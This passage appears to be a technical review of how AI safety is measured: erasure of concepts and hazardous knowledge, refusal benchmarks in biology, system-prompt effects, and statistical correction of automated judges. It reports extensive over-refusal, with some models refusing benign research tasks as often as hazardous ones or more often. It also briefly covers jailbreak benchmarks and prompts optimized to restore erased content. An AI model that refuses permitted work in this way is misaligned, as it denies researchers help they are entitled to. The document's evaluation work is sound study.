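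OVERT counts a harmful prompt as handled safely if the system refuses or produces a harmless picture, but it counts a benign prompt as a false positive only if the system refuses. A system that drew something other than what the user asked for, without saying so, would therefore do well on both kinds of prompt. Erased models fail in this way, so using OVERT on them would require checking that the picture matches the prompt.

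### Hazardous knowledge in language models

Developers can also try to erase a body of facts from a language model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Ordinary biology and medicine share those facts, so the evaluator has to ask the model questions about both the target facts and these neighboring subjects.

The best-known test of this kind is the WMDP benchmark from 2024, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The same paper introduced RMU, an erasure method that disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping it steady on ordinary text. On a model with seven billion parameters, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell by only about one point, but it fell much more in virology and computer security,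 the subjects closest to what RMU was meant to remove. The average over all 57 subjects hid these losses, just as COCO scores hide missing cameras.

Multiple-choice scores also need correcting for guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% right. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, a score of 64% before the edit means it knew about 52% of the answers, and 31% afterward means it still knows about 8%. The edit therefore removed about 85% of what the model knew, although its score fell by only about half. With the same correction, a drop from 64% to 55% on neighbors means the model lost about a quarter of its knowledge of them.

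Pairing is also less exact here than with images, because a correct answer before the edit may have been a lucky guess. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order helps separate knowledge from luck. Even then, a low score shows only that the model can't pick out the right answer, not whether it could still help someone who asked for a plan or has become less useful to a nurse who asks how an infection spreads. Testing for these requires written answers to both kinds of request and someone qualified to grade them.

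## Experiments on refusal in language models

Refusals are relatively easy to count because users can see them. Evaluators need both safe and unsafe prompts to measure both kinds of error. XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, was the first benchmark for over-refusal. Its safe prompts contain words that sound dangerous, such as "kill" in a question about killing a computer process. Its unsafe prompts use similar wording for requests that a model should refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that XSTest also showed that system prompts stressing safety can increase both correct and false refusals.

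OR-Bench, a later benchmark by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, has 80,000 prompts. Among 32 models, those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. As with the image services in OVERT, the correlation doesn't show whether the models share an ROC curve. Three benchmarks from 2026 allow a closer look in biology, where vaccine research and weapons work share much of their vocabulary.

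### RefusalBench: one task, three proteins

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. Within a set, only the target protein changes. In one set, the first prompt is a request for a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein. The second prompt replaces EGFR with a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third with a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of restricted agents. Weidener and colleagues call these versions benign, borderline and dual-use. They gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times and used other language models to classify the answers.

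A *strict refusal* either declines the task or sidesteps it. The overall strict refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. In the table, refusals of benign prompts are false positives. The table gives Youden's J (sensitivity minus false positive rate) twice, first with the dual-use prompts as target requests and then with 15 plainly harmful prompts from a separate check.

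| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J, dual-use | J, plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
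| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi has the highest refusal rate, but it refuses benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Anyone who used refusal rates to choose the safest model would therefore pick one that refuses almost everyone. xAI's Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate and first by J.

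J also depends on a model's position on its ROC curve. Opus 4.5 has a lower J than Grok but a higher discriminability (d′), at about 3.3 against 2.8. Opus 4.5 refused every dual-use prompt, so its d′ relies on the usual correction for rates of 100%. Counting each prompt once instead of five times narrows the gap to 2.7 against 2.6. The two models may therefore be about equally good at telling the prompts apart, with Opus 4.5 much more likely to refuse.

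Weidener and colleagues describe the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 as a regression because refusals of benign prompts rose from 33% to 77% while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. The added refusals clearly hinder researchers, but the test could not show an improvement on dual-use prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. If both versions had the same binormal ROC curve and Opus 4.7 only had a lower threshold for refusing, sensitivity would have risen from about 99.8% to 99.997%, a difference too small to detect with 47 dual-use prompts. The results are therefore consistent with either a worse detector or the same detector with a lower threshold.

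Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores differ the most between the two J columns. It refused 17% of the dual-use prompts but 96% of the plainly harmful ones. The dual-use prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might serve as an antidote. A permissive policy would allow full answers to many of these prompts, which would make those prompts benign. Gemini's low score in the first column could therefore reflect a different policy rather than a poor detector. Grok's lead is more convincing because it holds in both columns.

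Gemini's answers to the dual-use prompts are also hard to classify as refusals or non-refusals. It gave full help in 16% of cases and hedged, partial help in 64%. Nine of the 18 leading models gave partial help on at least a tenth of these prompts while refusing fewer than half. A refusal rate counts every partial answer as a failure to refuse, whether or not it contains anything dangerous.

Hedging isn't good evidence of caution, though. Of the 540 partial answers that these nine models gave to dual-use prompts, 32% cited a safety concern. Across 18 of the 19 models (all except Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super), hedged answers made up 18.0% of responses to benign prompts and 13.5% of responses to dual-use ones. Excluding refusals, these 18 models hedged about as often on average in response to benign prompts (22%) as to dual-use ones (23%).

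The false positive rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. Anthropic's four models together refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme.

### BioTIER: open questions about dangerous topics

For *BioTIER* (2026), Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, had 15 specialists write 542 prompts. Of these, 249 concern topics that could lead to a catastrophe, such as obtaining live samples of dangerous pathogens. Another 149 concern useful research that someone could misuse, which Marshall and colleagues would open to verified scientists but not to the general public. The other 144 are benign and cover 24 themes, ten of which are close to the boundary with the other two groups.

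Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. Refusal rates on the 398 target requests ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share. The next table adds d′ and the criterion c, which is lower for models that refuse more readily. For Opus 4.8 and Grok, the table gives the range of false positive rates for the group of models in which Marshall and colleagues place them.

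| Model | Sensitivity | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% | 2.5 | −0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 21.3% | 2.5 | −0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 10.6–13.7% | 2.7–2.9 | −0.27 to −0.19 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 2.2–4.7% | 2.5–2.9 | 0.41 to 0.58 |

These four models refuse benign prompts at very different rates, but their d′ values are close together, so much of the difference in refusal rates could come from the threshold. The d′ values may also overstate how well all four models distinguish target requests from benign prompts, because BioTIER's benign prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its target requests. A model could raise its d′ partly by refusing long, practical questions.

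Misses clustered in one theme, which accounted for 42% to 45% of the target requests answered by each of the four models with the highest sensitivity. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Marshall and colleagues withhold its name for safety reasons. A second model would add little protection on this theme, since it would probably miss the same requests.

A person can also take a refused question to another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 target requests. Even without such permissive models, someone who tried Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 in July could have got answers to about 60% of the requests.

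Those July figures come from a second test. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May and again on 2 July 2026, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Target requests refused, May | Target requests refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Answer rates on benign prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points for any of the four. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that a model can become safer without over-refusing, with Gemini as the main example.

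That fairly describes Gemini's change for a user, but it doesn't prove that the detector improved. Near the lower left of an ROC curve, a small rise in false positives can bring a large rise in sensitivity. If Gemini refused 0.2% of benign prompts in May, moving along a bell-curve ROC to 73.5% sensitivity would have raised that rate to only 1.6%. Starting from 1%, the same move would have raised it to 5.6%, and the second test would have detected the increase. Whether the detector improved therefore depends on the starting rate, which 144 prompts can barely measure.

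Other evidence suggests that Google did more than move a threshold. In May, Gemini itself produced all of its refusals. By July, almost all of them came from the API, the interface other software uses to reach the model, where a provider can run a separate filter with a different curve. GPT-5.5 and Grok became more permissive over the same weeks, but their benign answers barely changed either, so the looser settings gained their users very little on these prompts.

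Scores this unstable are hard to compare across dates, and a model's rank also depends on which other models are included. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam a refusal score of 64.6% on BioTIER's target requests, second among 13 models. In Marshall and colleagues' May runs, every full-size GPT-5 model refused more than Beam did.

### BioSecBench-Refusal: hazards hidden in files

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents, which work in steps and can open files and run software. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research. In one, the agent designs small proteins that bind to a toxin from cobra venom, as scientists do when developing antivenom. The other 46 tasks hide a hazard, usually in attached data. In one of these, a user wants to produce and purify the protein described in a sequence file, and the only way to learn that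 the protein is toxic is to analyze the file.

The experiment covered 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Each combination attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and the two rates had a correlation of 0.91. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work. J is negative for these combinations, so they separate the tasks less well than refusing at random would.

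Wintermute and colleagues don't regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe and accept that a developer might reasonably refuse some of them. But a system that refuses them more often than the tasks with hidden hazards is reacting to the wrong feature. The routine tasks contain terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the hazardous tasks lack obvious warning words. Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his "daily experience is one of frustration" when he uses leading models for bioengineering.

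In a second version of the experiment, instead of doing each task, the agents judged whether someone should accept it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when doing them. Wintermute and colleagues take this as an early sign that reasoning helps. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks, not counting those by the API filter, also rose, from 4% to 20% in the configuration they describe. False positives rose more than correct rejections, which looks more like a lower threshold for rejecting tasks than better discrimination between hazardous and routine ones. The comparison is rough, because the filter blocked many tasks before the model could judge them, and a rejection of a hazardous task counted only if the agent also gave a suitable reason.

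### Why the benchmarks disagree

SecureBio concludes that developers can raise sensitivity without more false refusals, and its example is one model before and after a change. In BioSecBench-Refusal, sensitivity and false refusals rise together across models, with a correlation of 0.91. This difference in comparison explains some of the apparent conflict, because a correlation across models doesn't measure how well any of them discriminates. In RefusalBench, for example, the rates that Weidener and colleagues report for benign and dual-use prompts have a correlation of 0.79 across the 19 models, even though Grok separates the two kinds of prompt well.

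The difference between open and hidden hazards can explain why models so often failed to refuse the hazardous tasks, which a correlation can't. In BioTIER, the dangerous request is in the text, so a filter that reads the text can detect it. In BioSecBench-Refusal, the decisive evidence is often in a protein sequence. A filter that doesn't analyze the sequence misses that evidence, and lowering its threshold blocks more harmless tasks along with more hazardous ones. The same change in threshold would therefore appear to block very few additional harmless tasks on the first benchmark and a great many on the second.

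API filters are another possible explanation. They produced most of the refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal, where GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues attribute to a few standard refusal templates rather than reasoning about each case. When they changed the system prompt for five models on a sample of 36 prompts, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. A filter that works largely independently of the system prompt would produce this pattern.

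But a filter can discriminate well when the hazard is explicit. Gemini's improvement on BioTIER came with the switch to refusals at the API, and its answers to benign questions hardly got worse. The location of the refusal therefore can't explain the disagreement by itself, and whether the hazard is hidden seems to matter more.

Filters may still do extra damage in agentic work. Wintermute and colleagues point out that a single refusal can end a long task. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of steps and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about a third of harmless 20-step tasks. Measuring the false positive rate on single questions would not reveal this.

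The benchmarks also score similar requests in opposite ways. Refusing to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin raises a model's sensitivity in RefusalBench, which classes the request as dual-use, but refusing to design one that binds to cobra toxin counts against the model in BioSecBench-Refusal, which classes it as routine. The same change to a model could therefore improve one score and worsen the other.

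The choice of benign prompts matters as much. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench and 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, but no more than about 2% of the benign prompts in BioTIER. To test the explanations directly, researchers could write two versions of a task, with the same hazard stated openly in one and hidden in a file in the other, and run both with the API filter on and off. Without such a test, the size of each effect can only be guessed.

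### What a system prompt changes

Developers often adjust refusals through the system prompt because rewriting it is quick and requires no training. In a November 2026 study, Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts and tested them on 13 models. Each prompt set one of eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Some prompts described the priority vaguely, others gave explicit conditions, and the most detailed also included instructions for cases of doubt.

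Ten models with public weights received 850 requests under each prompt, 600 unsafe and 250 safe. Averaged over all 13 models, c was 0.55 with prompts that put answering first and 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first, and it was lower for every model with the latter. For a model with average discriminability, this drop in average c would raise sensitivity from about 74% to 81% and the false positive rate from about 4% to 7%.

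The choice of priority affected discriminability (d′) much less than it affected the criterion for refusing (c). It explained only 8% of the variation in d′ but 29% of that in c, once differences between models and levels of detail were set aside. More detailed prompts also made models readier to refuse, without a reliable change in d′. Discriminability differed much more between models. Among those with public weights, d′ ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model based on Llama to 3.02 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. A developer who wants fewer errors of both kinds would therefore probably gain more from changing the model than from changing the system prompt.

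There is much less evidence for the strongest models. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. All 13 models shared 28 requests, of which only eight were unsafe. Repeating these under 72 system prompts adds many answers but no new kinds of harm. If a model handled one unsafe request differently, its sensitivity would change by 12.5 percentage points. The reported d′ values of 4.08 for Gemini, 3.14 for Astra and 2.88 for Opus 5.5 therefore can't establish a ranking.

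The main finding about system prompts is more secure, because it also holds for the ten models with the full set of requests. However, it applies to the models' own behavior and is weak evidence about API filters, because Gupta and Tanwisuth left out empty responses that a provider had blocked for the three frontier models. They also counted a safe alternative as a non-refusal, so their analysis records a miss when a model declines a dangerous request but offers harmless help, even though a safety team might be pleased with that answer. A language model assigned these labels from the responses alone and agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105.

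### Claude on the API and on claude.ai

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) allows a similar comparison with a system prompt in actual use. Anthropic tested its models through the API without a system prompt, and again with the claude.ai system prompt. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reports the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response and the share of benign requests that the model refused. The last two columns show these shares as sensitivity and false positive rate.

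| Model and setting | Harmless responses | Over-refusals | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, API | 96.34% | 0.09% | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5, claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, API | 96.67% | 0.59% | 4.4 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, claude.ai | 99.20% | 1.54% | 4.6 | −0.12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, API | 94.67% | 0% | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% | 5.3 | 0.05 |

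Moving Opus 5 to claude.ai reduced its harmful responses by more than half and made false refusals five times as common. The criterion fell by 0.46, nearly twice the difference between Gupta and Tanwisuth's answering and refusing prompts. Discriminability hardly changed, and the margins of error include no change. Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the system prompt with the better handling of harmful requests, but on these figures they mainly made Opus 5 more cautious.

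Whether the extra caution was worthwhile depends on the prevalence of harmful requests and how serious each kind of error is. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the test rates apply to real traffic. Out of 100,000 requests, the system prompt would prevent 22 harmful responses and add about 376 false refusals, or 17 for each harmful response prevented. At 0.1% prevalence, it would add about 173 for each one prevented. Both ratios are probably too high for an ordinary service, because Anthropic's benign requests all touch on sensitive subjects and most everyday requests don't.

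The d′ values need more caution than the percentages because a harmless response can be a safe redirection as well as a refusal. A redirection counts as a success on a harmful request but normally doesn't count as a refusal on a benign one. A model that gave safe, limited help to everyone could score 100% for harmless responses and 0% for over-refusals without distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones. This difference in scoring may be one reason why Opus 5 appears to have a d′ near 5, while Gupta and Tanwisuth report less than 3 for the newer Opus 5.5. The same problem applies to the change in c, since the system prompt may have led the model to redirect, rather than refuse, more often.

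Fable 5.1 has no d′ for the API because it refused none of the benign requests. It also had the lowest share of harmless responses in the group. Anthropic traces most of the model's shortfall against Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for injection but gave specific details about injecting more safely. Anthropic's graders flagged many such answers for their practical detail, even when the answers discouraged drug use, though a drug charity might well have graded them differently.

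Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. This partly explains why over-refusal is below 2% here, while Claude models refused 32% to 77% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench, where researchers used the public API with its filters. The models and subjects also differ. A biologist choosing a model would learn little from the lower figure.

Fable 5.1 did worse in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. On single requests, 99.3% of its responses on the API were harmless. When a simulated user developed the subject over several messages, the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of conversations. The claude.ai prompt raised this to 94%, but Anthropic reports no false refusal rate for long benign conversations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgment rather than general caution.

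### Training models to tell requests apart

Training could help a model distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, which a system prompt usually doesn't do. A stock apology is the same whether the request concerned a bomb or a virus, so a model trained on such refusals may learn to associate refusing with alarming words. Training on answers that include reasons could help the model learn what makes one request dangerous and a similar one harmless.

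FalseReject, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues released in 2025, applies this idea to benign neighbors. It provides test prompts and training examples in 44 safety categories, with answers that include explicit reasoning about the request. According to Marshall and colleagues, training on it can reduce over-refusal without compromising safety. If the false positive rate falls and sensitivity stays the same on equally difficult target requests, the model has moved to a higher ROC curve.

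Such a result proves less when the target requests are easy to recognize. Suppose training cuts false refusals from 40% to 10%, and the model refused 98% of target requests beforehand. If training had only raised the threshold, sensitivity would fall to about 85%, assuming a bell-curve ROC, and any reasonable test would detect that drop. But if the target requests were so blatant that the model had refused 99.9% of them, the same shift would lower sensitivity only to 98%. An evaluator could easily describe that as no loss of safety, even though misses would be 20 times as common. Testing on benign neighbors and blatant target requests would therefore show the full drop in false refusals but hide most of the loss in sensitivity.

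Training on rationales instead of refusal statements extends the approach to harmful requests by having the model learn from an explanation of why it should decline. This could raise d′, but it could also change how willing the model is to refuse in general. Training on correct answers had both effects in the tool-use experiments of Dong and colleagues. A fall in over-refusal after such training therefore does not by itself show that the rationales worked. The evaluator also needs to measure sensitivity on disguised target requests before and after training, counting safe alternatives the same way each time.

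## Errors made by the detectors and judges that do the scoring

Nearly every error rate in the experiments on erased models and refusals comes from an automated scorer, and people check at most a sample of its results. Unless otherwise noted, sensitivity and specificity in this section describe how well the scorer recognizes harmful outputs.

A detector that misses churches makes the erasure of "church" look more thorough than it is. If the developer has erased "castle" and is checking that the model can still draw churches, the same misses make intact churches count as damage. They can therefore raise both the removal system's measured sensitivity and its measured false positive rate. Such misses are common. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested ResNet-50, an object classifier common in erasure papers, on images from Stable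 Diffusion. It recognized 76% of the churches and 70% of the parachutes.

### NudeNet and Q16

Papers on erasing nudity commonly use NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score, or Q16, which classifies a whole image as harmful or safe. Liu and colleagues ran both on equal numbers of nude and non-nude images from three sources. The false positive rates below are calculated from their reported precision.

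| Scorer | Images | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | NudeNet's own collection | 49.9% | 0.5% |
| NudeNet | Stable Diffusion's training data | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| NudeNet | Generated by Stable Diffusion | 56.9% | 0.2% |
| Q16 | NudeNet's own collection | 38.7% | 17.2% |
| Q16 | Stable Diffusion's training data | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| Q16 | Generated by Stable Diffusion | 5.8% | 0.8% |

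At the rate in the bottom row, the detector would label 94% of a model's images clean even if every image contained nudity.

Liu and colleagues tested NudeNet on 300 obviously nude images from each of three sources, paired with benign images, and checked the results by hand. NudeNet found no exposed body part in 32% of the nude images from its own collection, 42% of those from the training data and 27% of the generated ones. False detections were rare, with at most 13 per source in 1,800 decisions covering six kinds of body part.

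An October 2026 audit found that a detector can also flag nudity that isn't there. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion and then tried to bring it back with specially optimized prompts. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, but under their own stricter rule, none showed recognizable nudity. They show examples in which NudeNet reacted to censor-like blur, male torsos, armor and puppets.

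Both findings can be right because their images and definitions of nudity differ. Liu and colleagues used pictures that were mostly either clearly nude or clearly not, while an edited model pushed to produce nudity generates many borderline images. Liu and colleagues also count an exposed male chest as nudity, which Xiang and colleagues don't, so some of the 36 detections may be correct under the broader definition.

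The stricter rule uses two answers from LlavaGuard, a vision-language model (one that reads both images and text) built to judge image safety: whether the anatomy is recognizable and whether the picture as a whole is a nude. An image counts as nude only if both answers are yes and either the anatomy answer is especially confident or NudeNet's score is at least 0.70. Xiang and colleagues chose the cut-offs using 83 labelled images and report the rule's accuracy on the same 83. It caught 15 of the 19 nude images and flagged none of the other 64. Even without the problem of reusing the images, 15 out of 19 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 54% to 94%.

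The choice of scorer also affects how the methods rank. NudeNet counted the optimized prompts as successful against VisualErase in 30.5% of cases and against SalUn, a rival method, in 13.4%. Under the stricter rule, the prompts' success rate against VisualErase is 0%, so SalUn can at best tie with it. VisualErase's developers wrote that rule, which is a good reason to have someone else label the disputed images.

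### Detector thresholds and collapsed images

NudeNet's count depends on the confidence score at which the evaluator accepts a detection. Xiang and colleagues used 0.45 when NudeNet was the only scorer, and 0.70 within their combined rule. Suppose two papers test equally good erasure methods, the first with a threshold of 0.45 and the second with 0.8. Of every 1,000 images from either model, 120 score above 0.45 and 40 score above 0.8. The first paper then reports residual nudity in 12% of images and the second in 4%, so the second method looks three times as good only because its threshold was higher.

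A count made at one detector threshold cannot generally be converted into a count at another, because the number of images that score between the two depends on the model. A model that often produces blurred or half-dressed people will have many more of these images than one whose people are either fully dressed or fully nude. Evaluators can avoid the problem by publishing the detector's highest score for each image, so that others can recount at any threshold.

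Measuring the fall in detections from the unedited model to the edited one doesn't fully correct for detector errors either, because the detector may miss a larger share of the edited model's nudity. Suppose the unedited model draws nudity in 80% of images and NudeNet catches 70% of those, so it flags 56% of all images. The edited model still draws nudity in 40% of images, but much of it is partly hidden and NudeNet catches only 30% of those, so it flags 12% of all images. The measured fall is 79%, although the true fall is 50%.

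A nudity detector also can't tell a clothed person from a ruined picture. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to sort images into four groups: safe, partial violation, full violation and not relevant. On one set of 79 nudity prompts, the erasure method RECE produced no full violations, but 46% of its images contained no recognizable person. A detector that checks only for nudity could give RECE a nearly perfect score on those prompts.

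Kil and colleagues compared this judge with 20 people. It agreed with them on 93.0% of images in the sexual category, 90.0% for violence, 78.6% for hate and 70.0% for harassment. Each figure is rough because there were about 40 images per category. An agreement rate combines misses with false alarms, so readers can't tell from it whether the judge makes a removal system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

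### A language-model judge checked against people

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the two kinds of error separately. MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The benchmark's evaluator is a group of language models that first checks whether a response is a refusal and decodes any disguised text. It then gives the response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and one for how far it would help someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation.

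Judged against human labels, the evaluator passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, giving it a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 62.1%. Maple and colleagues tuned it to keep misses low and chose it as the best balanced of the candidates they tested.

Suppose a removal system lets through 5% of target requests, and an evaluator scores 1,000 responses to such requests. If the evaluator flags about 42 of the 50 harmful responses and about 360 of the 950 harmless ones, the apparent harmful rate is about 40%, eight times the true rate. The removal system's sensitivity would appear to be 60%, when it is actually 95%.

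### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the scorer's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove this bias. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful responses, $p$ the share that the scorer flags, and $Se$ and $Sp$ the scorer's sensitivity and specificity. The flagged responses consist of the harmful ones it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

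Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\theta + (1 - Sp)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. In the example, $(0.402 + 0.621 - 1)/(0.836 + 0.621 - 1)$ gives the true rate of 5%.

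Lee and colleagues also show that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below $(1-Sp)/(2-Se-Sp)$ and too low when it is above. This crossover point is 70% for the MLCommons evaluator, so it overestimates harm in any reasonably safe system. For NudeNet on generated images it is about 0.6%, so NudeNet underestimates nudity in almost any test where some remains. If NudeNet flagged 10% of a model's images, the corrected rate would be about 17%, provided the error rates that Liu and colleagues found apply to those images.

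The correction divides by the scorer's Youden's J, which is 0.457 for the MLCommons evaluator, so any error in the numerator more than doubles. Estimating the evaluator's specificity at 0.60 instead of 0.621 would lower the corrected rate in the example from 5% to about 0.4%, and estimating it at 0.642 would raise the rate to about 9%.

Mistakes of that size are hard to avoid. Maple and colleagues had 859 human-labeled responses. Even if all had been harmless, the 95% margin of error on specificity would be about three percentage points either way, which becomes almost seven points on the corrected rate. The true margin is probably wider, because only some of the responses were harmless and all 859 came from just 15 original prompts.

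A more serious problem is that the correction gives impossible results for the benchmark's own figures. The benchmark reports violations in 11.08% of responses to plain prompts and 18.65% of responses to disguised ones, which the correction turns into harmful rates of −59% and −42%. A scorer that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report a rate of at least 37.9% on average, even if no response were harmful. The evaluator must therefore have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than in the human-labelled set, possibly because the benchmark's responses included more outright refusals, which are easy to score.

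A corrected rate well below zero is a warning that the error rates were measured on a different kind of response from the ones being scored. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval sets negative values to zero, so an evaluator should also check the value before that step.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. In *prediction-powered inference*, the scorer labels every response, people label a random sample of them, and the evaluator subtracts the scorer's average error in the sample from its overall result:

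$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of all responses that the scorer flags, and $m$ is the number of responses that people label. $\hat Y_j$ is the scorer's label for response $j$ and $Y_j$ is the human label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Suppose the scorer flags 40.2% of 10,000 responses. In a random sample of 500, it flags 203 and people flag 27, a difference of 35.2 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from 40.2% gives a corrected rate of 5.0%.

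*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The paper also studies a tuned version, PPI++, which gives the scorer's verdicts less weight when they predict human verdicts poorly. The next table uses the paper's formulas to show how many responses people would need to label to estimate a true harmful rate of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. It assumes that the scorer can label an unlimited number of responses and that people label a random sample.

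| Method | With the MLCommons evaluator | With 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 42,000 | 510 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9,400 | 460 |
| PPI++ | 1,750 | 400 |

With the MLCommons evaluator's error rates, both the Rogan–Gladen correction and basic prediction-powered inference give less certain estimates than human labels alone. The evaluator's false flags far outnumber the few harmful responses, and correcting for them adds more uncertainty than its scores remove. PPI++ avoids this loss by giving the evaluator very little weight, but it then saves only about 4% of the human labels, compared with more than three quarters for a good scorer. When the harmful rate is low, it is therefore worth checking whether labeling a random sample by hand, without a scorer, would cost less than correcting a scorer's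 results.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one set of error rates for many systems, while prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of human labels from each system. Lee and colleagues show that this reuse works even if the systems have very different harmful rates, as long as the scorer's chance of error depends only on whether the response is harmful. The labels used to estimate the error rates don't have to come from a random sample, so testers can collect more labels for harmful or harmless responses, whichever reduces the uncertainty most. With the MLCommons evaluator and a 5% harmful rate, that would mean labeling about 25 harmless responses for each harmful one.

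### Ranking systems with a shared scorer

A biased scorer can still rank systems correctly on average, even if the rates it reports are wrong. This holds when $Se$ and $Sp$ are the same for all systems and $J$ is above zero, because the apparent rate then rises whenever the true rate does. Developers often defend biased scorers this way, arguing that they treat every system alike.

Scoring errors shrink the measured differences between systems. Suppose system X lets through 5% of target requests and system Y 10%. With the MLCommons evaluator's error rates, the measured figures would be 40.2% and 42.5%. The twofold difference would look trivial, and detecting it reliably would take about 17 times as many responses as with a perfect scorer.

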